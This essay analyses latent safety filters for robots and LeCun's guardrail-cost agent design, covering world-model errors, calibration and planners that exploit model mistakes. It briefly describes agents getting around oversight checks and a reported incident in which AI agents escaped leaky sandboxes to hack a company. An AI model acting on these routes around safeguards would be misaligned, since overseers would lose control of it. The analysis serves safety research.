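# What failures of robot safety filters imply for guardrail costs in general AI agents

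## How a robot safety filter uses a learned model

A safety filter is the part of a robot's control system that checks each action before the robot takes it, and replaces or corrects the action if a model predicts that it leads to failure. The actions can come from any source, such as a planner (a search procedure that looks for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost), a neural network that imitates human demonstrations, or a person with a hand controller. Older filters use equations of motion that engineers write by hand. Since 2025, several robotics groups have instead built filters on a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. Such a filter can be wrong wherever its world model is wrong, and the robotics literature now reports a fair number of measured failures. These failures matter outside robotics because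 some designs for general AI agents rely on a similar component called a guardrail cost, which is a fixed, untrainable cost term that penalises predicted unsafe states while the agent plans.

### The world model

A world model has an encoder and a dynamics model. The encoder compresses sensor readings, such as two camera images and the angles of an arm's joints, into a list of numbers called the latent state, written z. The dynamics model takes z and a candidate action and predicts the next latent state, z′. It can then take z′ and another action to predict the state after that, so a computer can simulate a long sequence of actions without moving the real arm. Roboticists call this "imagination".

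Training requires only recordings of what the sensors registered, what the robot did, and what the sensors registered next. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) points out that this differs from classical control, where a designer specifies the state variables, such as position and velocity. If the sensors cannot measure one of those variables directly, an estimator can still track how uncertain its value is. In a latent world model, training determines what z contains, and nobody has a list of the variables.

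### The check on each action

The designer starts from a failure set, the states that the robot must never enter. For a car, these might be all positions that overlap an obstacle. A margin function l(z) represents this set by assigning each state z a number, positive outside the set and negative inside. If collision is the only danger, l can be the distance to the nearest obstacle.

The margin is not enough for a filter to go on. Actions that break no constraint now can still steer a system into states from which nothing will avert a failure, which *Human-AI Safety* treats as the basic problem of safety-critical control (*Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies it to conversations with AI systems as well as to machines). A car one metre from a wall at motorway speed has a positive margin and is certain to crash. The filter therefore uses a second number, the safety value V(z), which gives the worst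 moment of the best future still available:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

The inner "max" picks the action that leads to the state with the highest value. The outer "min" takes the lower of that value and the present margin, so the lowest margin along the way sets V. Suppose the margin is now 3, and the robot has two actions, one leading to a state of value 1 and the other to a state of value −2. The better action gives V = min{3, 1} = 1, so the robot is safe as long as it picks that action. If the better action led to a state of value −1, V would be −1 and the robot would eventually fail whatever it did, even though its present margin is 3. The definition is circular, since V appears on both sides. One way to solve it is to start with V equal to l and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle.

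With V in hand, the filter runs the same short routine at every time step:

1. The encoder turns the latest observation into z.
2. The task controller proposes an action.
3. The dynamics model predicts the state z′ that would follow.
4. If V(z′) is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action. If not, a backup policy takes over.

A backup policy is the behaviour that replaces a rejected action. It can be as simple as braking or retracting an arm, or it can choose the action with the highest safety value. The recoverable set consists of the states from which the backup policy can still avoid failure. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a robot that starts inside such a set stays there as long as the filter rejects every action that would lead out. This result assumes the predictions are correct. *Physical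 AI* (2026), a survey, also lists several practical conditions: the filter must meet its control deadlines, use up-to-date state estimates, and have a feasible corrective action available.

### From equations to latent states

Most filters belong to one of two mathematical families. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safety value V by solving an optimal control problem, which gives the largest safe set that the dynamics allow. A control barrier function is positive inside a chosen safe set, and the filter limits how fast it can decrease as the robot nears the edge. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed the second approach with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, using a small optimisation problem that a computer solves in real time.

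The simplest kind of reachability filter leaves the robot alone until the last moment, then switches abruptly to the backup policy. Wang and colleagues warn that this can make the robot chatter back and forth at the boundary of the safe set. A barrier filter makes smoother corrections because it looks for the permitted action closest to the one proposed. However, barrier functions are hard to find because there is no general method for constructing them, and a valid one may mark off a smaller safe set than necessary.

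Classical versions of both need a formula for the dynamics. The numerical reachability method also needs a short description of the state, because it lays a grid over every possible state. The main example in the tutorial by Wang and colleagues is a car on a race track, described by five numbers (two for position, then heading, speed and turn rate). There is no similarly short description for the state of an open bag of sweets.

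*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced the latent safety filter for such cases. It checks safety using the latent states of a learned world model. A small neural network learns to output l(z) from safe-or-failed labels on recorded images, so the filter needs no formula for the failure set. Reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, then approximates V and the backup policy. All the trials take place inside the world model, so the robot can learn to avoid spills without causing more.

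The first test used a simulated car steering around an obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly on a grid. The latent filter used camera images and the car's heading to classify states as safe or certain to end in a collision. Its F1 score was 0.984, where 1 would mean no missed dangers and no false alarms, while a filter with access to the car's true state scored 0.987. The car was also started from 250 states in which it could still avoid a collision. The latent filter's backup policy avoided one from 240 of those states, and the true-state filter's policy did so from 246.

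In the next task, which had no distance rule, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over. One recorded sequence shows why a filter needs V as well as l. V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip and could no longer be kept from falling, while the margin function l turned negative at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the unfiltered controller toppled a block 36% of the time, even though its training had included a penalty for toppling. The filter reduced this to 20% and raised successful lifts from 64% to 80%. A competing filter, which estimated the risk of a violation, reduced toppling to 22% at its stricter setting but left 70% of runs unfinished.

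The researchers also tested the filter on a real robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random motion, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of lifts that spilled. They deliberately made one controller prone to spilling by training it on demonstrations in which the bag was secretly sealed. It spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single Skittle. A well-trained controller spilled one Skittle in its 15 runs with the filter and one without it, so the filter did not interfere with good behaviour.

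Fifteen runs is a small sample, and four spills would be a poor record if the robot were handling something more dangerous than sweets. Nakamura and colleagues claim no formal assurance, because errors can enter through the world model, the classifier and the learned value function. They note that even a perfect solution would guarantee only that the robot does all it can to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) points out that the classical guarantees assume known dynamics and a well-specified failure set, whereas a latent filter has to learn both from data.

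Two later designs improved on the original filter, though both still depend on the predictions of a learned world model. The filter in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop et al., 2025) corrects actions smoothly and doubled the rate of completed tasks compared with switching filters. *AnySafe* (Agrawal et al., 2025) lets a user set a new constraint at run time by showing the filter an image of what to avoid, whereas the original filter needed a new value function for every new constraint.

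### When the situation is new

In a last experiment, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy tested the filter with different bags and with a black cloth over the table. They replayed a lift known to cause a spill and let the filter intervene. It still worked with the cloth and with Skittles bags in other colours, but it failed to prevent spills with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and more papery. With the Classic bag, it began to intervene before the sweets fell out but did not stop the spill. The researchers guess that the pretrained encoder handled the unfamiliar bag well enough, but that the dynamics model had only learned how Skittles bags move.

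The general name for this is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. The resulting error may not be obvious. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a small example with a simulated car and a forbidden rectangle. The training recordings never showed the car entering the rectangle. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, it produced images of the car jumping to a safe spot outside. A safety value computed from those images wrongly indicates that the car is safe, so the filter lets it continue.

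The model lacks data here, and uncertainty that comes from a lack of data or knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. More recordings reduce it, but they don't reduce randomness in the world itself, such as the way a dropped sweet bounces. A filter that treats all randomness as epistemic uncertainty will block many harmless actions. Seo and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among several separately trained models, and have the filter avoid states where this uncertainty is high.

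### Choosing the threshold

Any such filter needs a threshold at which it starts to refuse actions. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from held-out examples, so that the error rate on new examples of the same kind stays below a chosen level. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) applies it to hazards, which are actions after which the backup policy can no longer prevent a failure. The engineer collects n hazards that were not used in training, and the filter gives each a score, higher for actions that look more dangerous. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down and δ is the share of hazards that the engineer is willing to let through. The filter refuses every action that scores at or above the threshold.

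With 99 held-out hazards and a level of 5%, k is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the threshold is the fifth-smallest hazard score. If a new hazard is of the same kind as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 are ranked by score. It gets past the filter only if it ranks among the lowest five, which has a 5 in 100 chance. By the same reasoning, the method needs at least 19 held-out hazards for a level of 5% and at least 999 for a level of 0.1%.

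"Of the same kind" formally means that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, so reordering them would not change their joint probability. This holds if all of them come independently from one distribution and the engineer fixed the scoring method before looking at the calibration set. Even then, the 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, as Mootz and colleagues stress, and a filter calibrated on an unlucky set of 99 examples can do worse.

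The guarantee also doesn't limit how many safe actions the filter refuses. A filter that assigned scores at random would satisfy it by refusing about 95% of all actions.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on a real arm that poured rice from an opaque bottle. They calibrated on 50 recorded spills with a target of 12%. For the version that relied on an ordinary camera, this meant allowing a movement only if the predicted probability of a spill was below 2%. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, 7 (14%) ended in a spill. The 95% confidence interval is 6% to 27%, so the result is consistent with the target, but only a weak test of it. The filter also blocked 82% of attempts when the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, because the camera could not show whether there was any rice inside.

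These guarantees concern scores. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) cautions that they do not by themselves prove a system safe under distribution shift, where new examples are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

### A car with weaker brakes

A car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. Its filter uses a model in which full braking slows the car by 8 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so the model predicts 400/16 = 25 m. If the margin l is the gap to the obstacle, the safety value V is the gap that will remain when the car has stopped, which is the present gap minus 25 m. The designer adds a 5 m buffer, so the filter intervenes when the gap is 30 m.

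On a wet road the brakes slow the car at only 4 m/s², so it needs 400/8 = 50 m to stop. At 30 m from the obstacle, the filter computes a safety value of +5 m when the true value is −20 m. It brakes fully at that point, as its rule requires. After 30 m of braking, the square of the speed is 400 − 2 × 4 × 30 = 160, and the car hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s.

Better monitoring during the stop would not have helped. A speed sensor would soon show that the car was slowing too little, but the backup policy was already braking as hard as it could, and it would have had to start 20 m earlier to stop in time. A bigger buffer would have helped, but nobody knew how big it needed to be. The error in the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so the designer's 5 m buffer is enough only up to about 9 m/s, and at 20 m/s the buffer would have to be 25 m. Calibration on 99 hazards from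 dry roads could not have shown how much more distance was needed. A car 40 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s can stop with 15 m to spare on a dry road, but on the wet road it is already too late to brake.

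## Guardrail costs in general agents and how they compare with robot filters

The filter in the braking example applied its rule correctly, but the car still crashed because the rule used a stopping distance from a model of dry roads. A guardrail cost in a general agent would sit in a similar place, between a learned model and the agent's actions. The best-known proposal for one comes from Yann LeCun, who chairs AMI Labs, a company that builds world models.

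### LeCun's architecture

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun describes an agent made of six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings, and a world model predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions. A cost module gives each state a number, its "energy", which measures the agent's discomfort. The actor plans by searching for the sequence of actions whose predicted states have the lowest total energy. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

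The cost module consists of a hard-wired intrinsic cost and a trainable critic. The intrinsic cost can include warning signals, such as an overload on a robot's joints, and drives, such as curiosity or a liking for human company. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. The critic learns from stored states and the costs that followed them to predict future intrinsic cost, so the agent does not have to simulate every plan to the end.

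LeCun writes the total cost of a state s as

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), with IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

where IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the critic. Each ICᵢ is a fixed function. The weights uᵢ are not fixed, because the configurator sets them so that the agent can concentrate on different subgoals at different times. LeCun suggests keeping the adjustment of the intrinsic cost as simple as this, since anything more complex could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails".

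The configurator could still switch off a guardrail by changing only its weight. If it set uᵢ close to zero, the function ICᵢ would stay as its designer wrote it but have almost no effect on the plan. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. A designer who wanted a dependable guardrail would have to hold its weight fixed as well as its function.

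To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module adds up their energies. The actor then revises the sequence to lower the total. All the modules are differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change in each action would change the cost. Once the actor has found a good sequence, the agent carries out the first action or the first few, observes the world again and replans. Control engineers call this model-predictive control.

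The agent doesn't always plan, however. Planning occupies its only world model, so LeCun adds a faster mode in which a policy network maps the state directly to an action. The network learns by imitating plans from the slower mode. The fast mode chooses actions without using the world model or the cost, so a guardrail can influence them only through what the network learned from those plans. A robot safety filter covers more actions because it checks every one, whatever its source.

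### Why LeCun calls the design safe by construction

The slides for LeCun's Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), separate guardrail costs from the other costs. A task cost measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal. Guardrail costs are immutable and apply to every state along the predicted path. LeCun also sketches a hierarchical version with guardrails at each level. In his example, a trip from his New York office to Paris divides into getting to the airport and catching a plane, and getting to the airport divides into going down to the street and hailing a taxi.

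LeCun's case for this design starts from a criticism of large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a probability p of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 37% for p = 1% and n = 100. LeCun concludes that nobody can fix this without a major redesign. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, and both assumptions are open to dispute. He argues that a planner would avoid the problem because it compares whole sequences of actions before carrying any out.

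In a February 2025 talk, transcribed in the Language Log blog post *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun asked for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He went further that July, in a conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said that the kind of system he proposes "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails", and so would be "safe by construction".

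In the same answer, LeCun said that designing or training the guardrails is "not a solved problem", though he thinks it is feasible. Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this is the main difficulty. LeCun said an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous as the next jetliner is to blow up, because engineers will refine AI systems as they have refined aircraft for decades. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, objected that governments regulate aviation far more heavily than AI. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driving assistance must already pass careful tests and get official approval.

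One claim is that the agent's structure prevents it from carrying out a plan that its guardrails forbid. Another is that serious harm in the world will be about as rare as an exploding airliner. These claims need different evidence. The first could hold perfectly while the second fails, because the guardrails are applied to the states the agent predicts, and harm to people depends on the states that actually occur.

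In his 2026 statements, LeCun emphasized prediction more than guardrails. He told an audience at Brown University that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). This is a good argument that a safe agent needs a world model, but not that a world model is enough. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation published in the journal *Daedalus*, LeCun and Manyika discuss world models and planning at length without mentioning guardrails.

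In an interview published on 1 October 2026, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about a recent run of incidents with AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents did exactly what their developers had asked, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". A sandbox restricts an agent from outside, whereas a guardrail cost works inside its planner, so the incidents provide little evidence about his own design. They do provide evidence against assuming that developers will get a safety component right before it has been tested.

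AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). It is targeting industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and health care, though LeCun said the applications would not arrive in the next year. We would learn more about his proposal from the results of a working guardrail in one of these fields than from any comparison with robot filters.

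### Plans that people can inspect

An agent that plans explicitly has the advantage that people can inspect its plans, even if its guardrails are imperfect. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post about the 2022 paper, argues that developers could examine the predicted states and stop any plan that contains a catastrophe before the agent acts. A network that goes directly from observations to actions has no such plan. A commenter on the post adds that explicit planning makes clear what caused each action, namely the agent's prediction that it would lead to a particular low-cost state.

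For this to work, people must be able to read the latent states. The post says this is achievable by tracing what the parts of the network compute. Some commenters disagree, and one expects interpretation to be extraordinarily hard in LeCun's design, though even harder in others. Each module must also perform only its own function. If developers train the whole agent together, the world model or the configurator might learn policies of its own, and the visible plan would no longer fully explain what the agent does. The post also concedes that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to model the checks and get around them.

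Inspection has a further limit, because the inspector sees the same predictions as the guardrail. In the earlier example of the simulated car, the world model's training data never showed the car entering a forbidden rectangle, so the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot outside. A guardrail that read only the car's position would have passed this plan. A person watching the predicted images would probably have rejected it, because people know that cars don't jump. So the less people know beyond what the model has learned, the less inspection adds.

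### Penalty, constraint or filter

LeCun describes guardrails in two ways that are not equivalent. In the Harvard slides, the planner minimises all the objectives, including the guardrails, while in the 2025 conversation, the system pursues its objective "subject to" the guardrails. Engineers would build these two designs differently, and a robot safety filter differs from both.

A weighted penalty adds the guardrail cost to the task cost. The planner minimises

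task cost + w × guardrail cost

where the weight w determines how much task success the planner will give up to avoid a given amount of predicted harm. It always has a plan to carry out, because even the worst plan has some total cost.

A hard constraint removes every plan whose predicted risk is above a limit, and the planner chooses the best of the rest. A plan above the limit is rejected no matter how well it would perform the task. If no plans remain, the designer needs another rule for what the agent should do.

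When the filter runs after planning, the planner chooses based on the task cost alone. The filter then checks that choice and can use a different world model from the planner's, which neither of the other designs does by itself.

Suppose a planner accepts a plan only if its gain on the task exceeds a penalty, which is the expected harm multiplied by a weight. If the plan would gain 50 and the world model predicts a 1% chance of a harm of size 1,000, the expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The planner accepts the plan at a weight of 1, where the penalty is 10, and rejects it at a weight of 10, where the penalty is 100. If the true chance is still 1% but the model predicts 0.01%, the calculated harm falls to 0.1. The penalty is then 0.1 at the lower weight and 1 at the higher, so the planner accepts the plan at both. The weight would have to exceed 500 for the planner to reject it.

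The next table adds a case with a gain of 500 and compares the penalty with a constraint and a filter, both of which allow a predicted risk of up to 0.1%.

| Design | Gain 50, predicted risk 1% | Gain 500, predicted risk 1% | Gain 50, predicted risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, weight 1 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Penalty, weight 10 | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| Hard constraint | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
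| Filter after planning | Refuses and uses the backup policy | Refuses and uses the backup policy | Accepts |

A constraint or a filter fixes the weakness in the middle column, where a large enough gain outweighs the harm. Neither helps in the last column, where the prediction is wrong by a factor of 100. A filter with its own world model might still catch that error, unless its model makes the same one, which may well happen if both models were trained on the same recordings.

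Adding costs together also lets a low-cost step offset a high-cost one. In the 2022 paper, the planner sums the energy over all the steps of a plan, and energy can be negative when the agent is in a pleasant state. A plan with an energy of +6 at one step and −8 at another totals −2, so the planner chooses it over a plan that stays at zero. The safety value V in a robot filter prevents this because it records only the worst moment.

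The Harvard slides also allow for planning on the worst case instead of the average. The planner would then count the full 1,000 for any harm that the model treats as a plausible outcome, and would reject the plan in the example even at a weight of 1. This is more cautious, but it depends on which outcomes the model treats as plausible. The worst case leaves out any harm that the model fails to predict. And if the threshold for plausibility is low, almost any action in an open-ended environment has some disastrous outcome, so the agent does nothing.

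### The inference from robots

The argument that robot failures tell us something about guardrail costs has four premises:

1. In both kinds of system, a fixed rule reads a learned prediction.
2. Robot world models have sometimes predicted that a dangerous action was safe.
3. A general agent's world model can make the same kind of mistake.
4. Nothing else in the agent catches the mistake before it does harm.

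If all four hold, an agent can comply fully with its guardrail cost and still cause the harm the cost was meant to prevent.

The shared structure is real, though the two systems don't fix the same parts.

| Part | LeCun's agent | Latent safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| State estimate | Learned | Learned |
| Prediction of the next state | Learned | Learned |
| Measure of harm | Fixed intrinsic cost | Learned margin function |
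| View beyond the plan or the next step | Learned critic | Learned safety value |
| Rule for choosing | Lowest total cost | Fixed threshold |

The robot filter has one more learned part, its margin function. Some robot failures may come from mistakes in that function, and these would not carry over to an agent with a hand-written cost. But a hand-written cost must take latent states as its input, and its writer has no list of what their numbers represent. The obvious alternative is to train a function on labelled examples and then freeze it, and LeCun's phrase "design or train" allows for this. The frozen function would keep any mistakes it learned in training.

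The critic resembles the safety value V, but V turns negative as soon as no action can prevent a crash, while the critic in LeCun's simplest scheme predicts the cost that usually follows a state. If the agent has always braked in time from a certain distance, the critic will have learned that the distance is harmless, and nothing in its training would change that estimate on a day when the brakes are weaker.

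The imagined jump out of the forbidden rectangle is enough to show that a robot's model can mistake danger for safety. It should also be uncontroversial that a general agent's model could do the same, since LeCun himself lists limited training data, representational power and computation among the reasons why predictions will be imperfect. People disagree about how often such mistakes will happen and how bad they will be.

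The weakest of the four claims is that nothing else will catch the mistake. The agent makes a new plan after every few actions, a person may inspect the plan, and a separate filter may check it. Any of these can correct the error if it shows up while there is still time to act, but on the wet road it showed up too late.

### How errors grow with the length of a plan

A planner feeds each prediction back into the world model, so errors in early predictions affect later ones. Suppose the model's prediction for a single step is wrong by at most e, measured as a distance between states. Suppose also that taking the same action in two states a distance d apart leads to states at most K × d apart. K describes how strongly the real world amplifies small differences.

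After one step, the error is at most e. During the second step, the world can stretch this error to Ke, and the model adds a new error of up to e, for a total of Ke + e. The third step gives at most K²e + Ke + e. After T steps the sum is

e(1 + K + K² + … + Kᵀ⁻¹) = e(Kᵀ − 1)/(K − 1)

With K = 1.1, the total error is about 16e after 10 steps and 1,164e after 50. With K = 1, errors add up without growing, so the totals are 10e and 50e. With K = 0.9, differences shrink at each step, and the total never exceeds 10e, however long the plan is.

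Suppose e is 1 cm and a plan takes a robot past a vase with 20 cm to spare. With K = 1.1, the prediction guarantees that the robot will miss the vase if it passes within the first 11 steps, when the error is at most 18.5 cm, but not if it passes at the 12th, when the error could reach 21.4 cm.

This limit is a worst case, and real errors will usually be much smaller. The total error reaches it only if every error points in the direction that the world amplifies most and K is at its maximum at every step. But the formula also assumes that e holds for states the model itself predicted, and after a few steps these may look like nothing in the training data. An engineer who measures e on held-out recordings and puts it into the formula can therefore get a total that is too low.

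Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, derive a gentler result for the type of world model that LeCun favours. A JEPA, or joint embedding predictive architecture, predicts the next latent state and makes no attempt to predict every pixel. Cui and colleagues study planning regret, which is the probability of reaching the goal with the best possible actions minus the probability of reaching it with the planned ones. Under their assumptions, the average regret over T steps is at most

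2 × T × c × √R

where R measures the model's error in training and c is a constant that depends on how often the start and goal states occur in the data. The limit grows in proportion to T, as the worst-case error does when K is 1. If each step contributes 0.01, the regret is at most 0.1 for a plan of 10 steps and 0.5 for one of 50. At 100 steps the limit reaches 1, and since no difference between two probabilities can exceed 1, it is no longer informative.

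The theorem doesn't contradict the exponential formula, because they measure different things. The theorem also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The main problem for guardrails is that Cui and colleagues limit the loss on the task, and their planner compares only the final predicted state with the goal. A robot that knocked over the vase and then arrived exactly where it should would have zero regret.

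Replanning removes much of the accumulated error, since the agent starts again from a new observation after every action or two. But it can't remove the error in predicting harms that become unavoidable long before they occur. In the simulated lifting task, the red blocks could no longer be prevented from falling 14 steps before they had fallen, so an agent whose guardrail cost applied only to fallen blocks would have had to look at least 14 steps ahead. With K = 1.1, the worst-case error over 14 steps is 28e.

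In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun agrees that detailed predictions get harder the further ahead they reach, and proposes a hierarchical model whose higher levels make longer-term predictions with less detail. A trip to Paris might then take five abstract steps instead of many thousands of small movements. For T = 5 and K = 1.1, the worst-case error is only about 6e, though e is now the error of a much coarser prediction. A guardrail at the upper level can respond only to harms that those coarser predictions still represent. The step "take a taxi to the airport" leaves out the cyclist beside the taxi door, so the guardrail one level down has to detect the cyclist.

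### The quality of the robot evidence

Researchers deliberately caused nearly all the robot failures described so far while testing filters. They sealed the bags of sweets in secret, replayed a lift known to cause a spill, and kept the forbidden rectangle out of the training recordings. These are sensible tests, and they show clearly how a filter can fail. They don't show how often one would fail in a kitchen or a warehouse, where nobody sets up such conditions on purpose.

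The samples are also small. For the spill-prone controller's 4 spills in 15 filtered runs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 55%. It is also unclear whether such tests overstate or understate how often filters fail. Researchers who introduce a new filter have a reason to choose tasks on which older ones do badly, which makes failures look more common than they are. On the other hand, a laboratory arm works at one table with one known hazard, watched by the people who built it, so failures may be more common in ordinary use, where conditions are less controlled.

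How much this matters depends on which of LeCun's claims is at issue. If "safe by construction" means that the architecture alone rules out harm, then a single clear mechanism by which a fixed rule can approve a dangerous action is a serious objection, even though researchers set it up deliberately. The documented failures of robot filters are enough to support that objection.

The comparison with jetliners is about how often failures happen, and the robot tests don't support either side. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, an engineer needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and for 1 in a million, about 3 million. Airlines have gathered that much evidence over decades of flights. Fifteen robot runs with a bag of sweets can't confirm a rate that low or rule it out for a different system with a different model.

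### Data, actions and unlabelled harms

The most hopeful difference between a general agent and these robots is the amount of training data. The filter for the bag of sweets had a world model trained on only 1,300 recordings, so its errors with stiffer bags are not surprising. V-JEPA 2, a world model of the type LeCun prefers, was trained on over a million hours of internet video. The paper's abstract, quoted in *AMI not AGI?*, reports that robot arms in two laboratories used a version of it to pick up and place objects, although the researchers had collected no data from the robots in either laboratory. A model that transfers this well might also have handled the stiffer bags.

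But most of those data show what happens in the world, not what happens when a robot takes a particular action. A guardrail cost depends on the part of V-JEPA 2 that predicts the results of actions, and that part learned from less than 62 hours of robot video, about one hour for every 16,000 hours of internet video. More internet video would help the model recognise a stiff paper bag, but it might not help it predict how the bag behaves in a gripper.

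A general agent would also choose from far more actions than a robot. A robot with five options at each of ten steps has about 10 million possible plans. With a thousand options at each step, there are 10³⁰, and no training set covers more than a tiny fraction of them. A planner searching such a space may choose plans whose predicted cost is low only because the model is wrong about them, a failure called model exploitation. Unlike the robot's table with a bag on it, a general agent's environment would also include people and other agents. LeCun notes that the world is especially unpredictable when it contains intelligent agents that may be adversarial.

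Curiosity and safety can also conflict when an agent's model is unsure. In the *Daedalus* conversation, LeCun hopes that future systems will predict how reliable their own predictions are, and says that when the outcome of an action is uncertain, one should take the action, observe the result and correct the model. He is talking about curiosity in scientists and in infants who throw toys from a highchair, and the advice is good there. The filter that Seo and colleagues built instead uses this information to keep the robot out of states where its models disagree. A curious agent with a guardrail would need both rules and a way to tell which uncertain actions are harmless.

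Labels may be the hardest part to transfer. A person can look at a photograph and say whether the sweets have spilled, and a few hundred such judgements are enough to train a margin function. But when an agent handles a company's correspondence, nobody can tell from a message whether it will lose the company a customer six months later, and if the customer does leave, the message may not be the reason. A controller for a chemical plant, which is closer to what AMI Labs has in mind, would be much more like the robots, because the engineers already know which temperatures and pressures are dangerous and the plant has instruments that measure them.

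## Planners that find and use the model's errors

Suppose the engineers at a chemical plant have trained a guardrail cost that recognises 99% of hazardous plans. An agent that plans with this cost can still choose a hazardous plan much more often than 1% of the time. Its planner compares many plans and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost, which may be a good plan or one that scores well only because the world model made a mistake. This is called model exploitation, and it can happen without any cunning, simply because the planner picks the best-looking of many uncertain options.

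### The best-looking plan of many

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the effect for business decisions, where analysts rank options by their estimated value. Suppose a planner's candidate plans are all equally good, and each predicted cost has an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The planner picks the plan whose error lowers its predicted cost the most, and this error tends to be larger when the planner compares more plans. The chosen plan looks better than it is by about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 candidates, 3.2 with 1,000 and 4.9 with a million. If a delivery robot's predicted journey times have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the route it chooses from a million will look nearly 10 minutes faster than it is.

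Real plans differ in quality, which weakens the effect. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, because an option that is much better than the rest will usually be chosen for its true value. If the plans' true values vary as much as the errors do, and both are normally distributed, about half of the chosen plan's apparent advantage is real. More search then makes the agent more overconfident, but it also finds better plans.

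Searching through more plans can lead a planner to choose a worse one when the model's errors are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose a planner draws equal numbers of familiar and strange plans. The model predicts the familiar plans' scores perfectly, and those scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Every strange plan has a true score of −3, but the model's predictions for these plans vary around that score with a standard deviation of 2. With 10 plans of each kind, the best familiar plan scores about 1.5 on average and the highest predicted score for a strange plan is about 0.1, so the planner usually picks a familiar plan with a good score. With a million of each, those averages rise to 4.9 and 6.7, so the planner usually picks a strange plan, whose true score is still −3.

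### A guardrail that misses one hazard in a hundred

A guardrail added as a hard constraint can reject 99% of hazardous plans and still leave the agent carrying one out. If 100,000 of a million plans are hazardous, 1,000 of them pass the guardrail. If each hazardous plan also does the task better than any safe plan, as a shortcut through a restricted area might, those 1,000 outrank all 900,000 safe plans, and the planner picks one of them.

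The same guardrail does much better as a filter on a single proposal. Suppose a policy that imitates human operators proposes one plan, and 10% of its plans are hazardous. If its choice is independent of the guardrail's errors, the chance that it proposes a hazardous plan and the filter lets it through is 0.10 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. Even if the proposer is a planner that optimizes only for the task, and so always proposes a hazardous plan, the filter stops it 99 times in 100. A cost inside the search is more likely to fail because the planner tests all 100,000 hazardous plans against it, and only one has to pass.

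If the guardrail misses each hazardous plan independently with probability m, the chance that at least one of N gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ᴺ

With 100,000 hazardous plans and a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of missing at least one is still 63%. Lowering that chance to 5% requires a miss rate of about 1 in 2 million. Under the conformal calibration rule given earlier, setting a threshold for that miss rate would require about 2 million held-out hazards.

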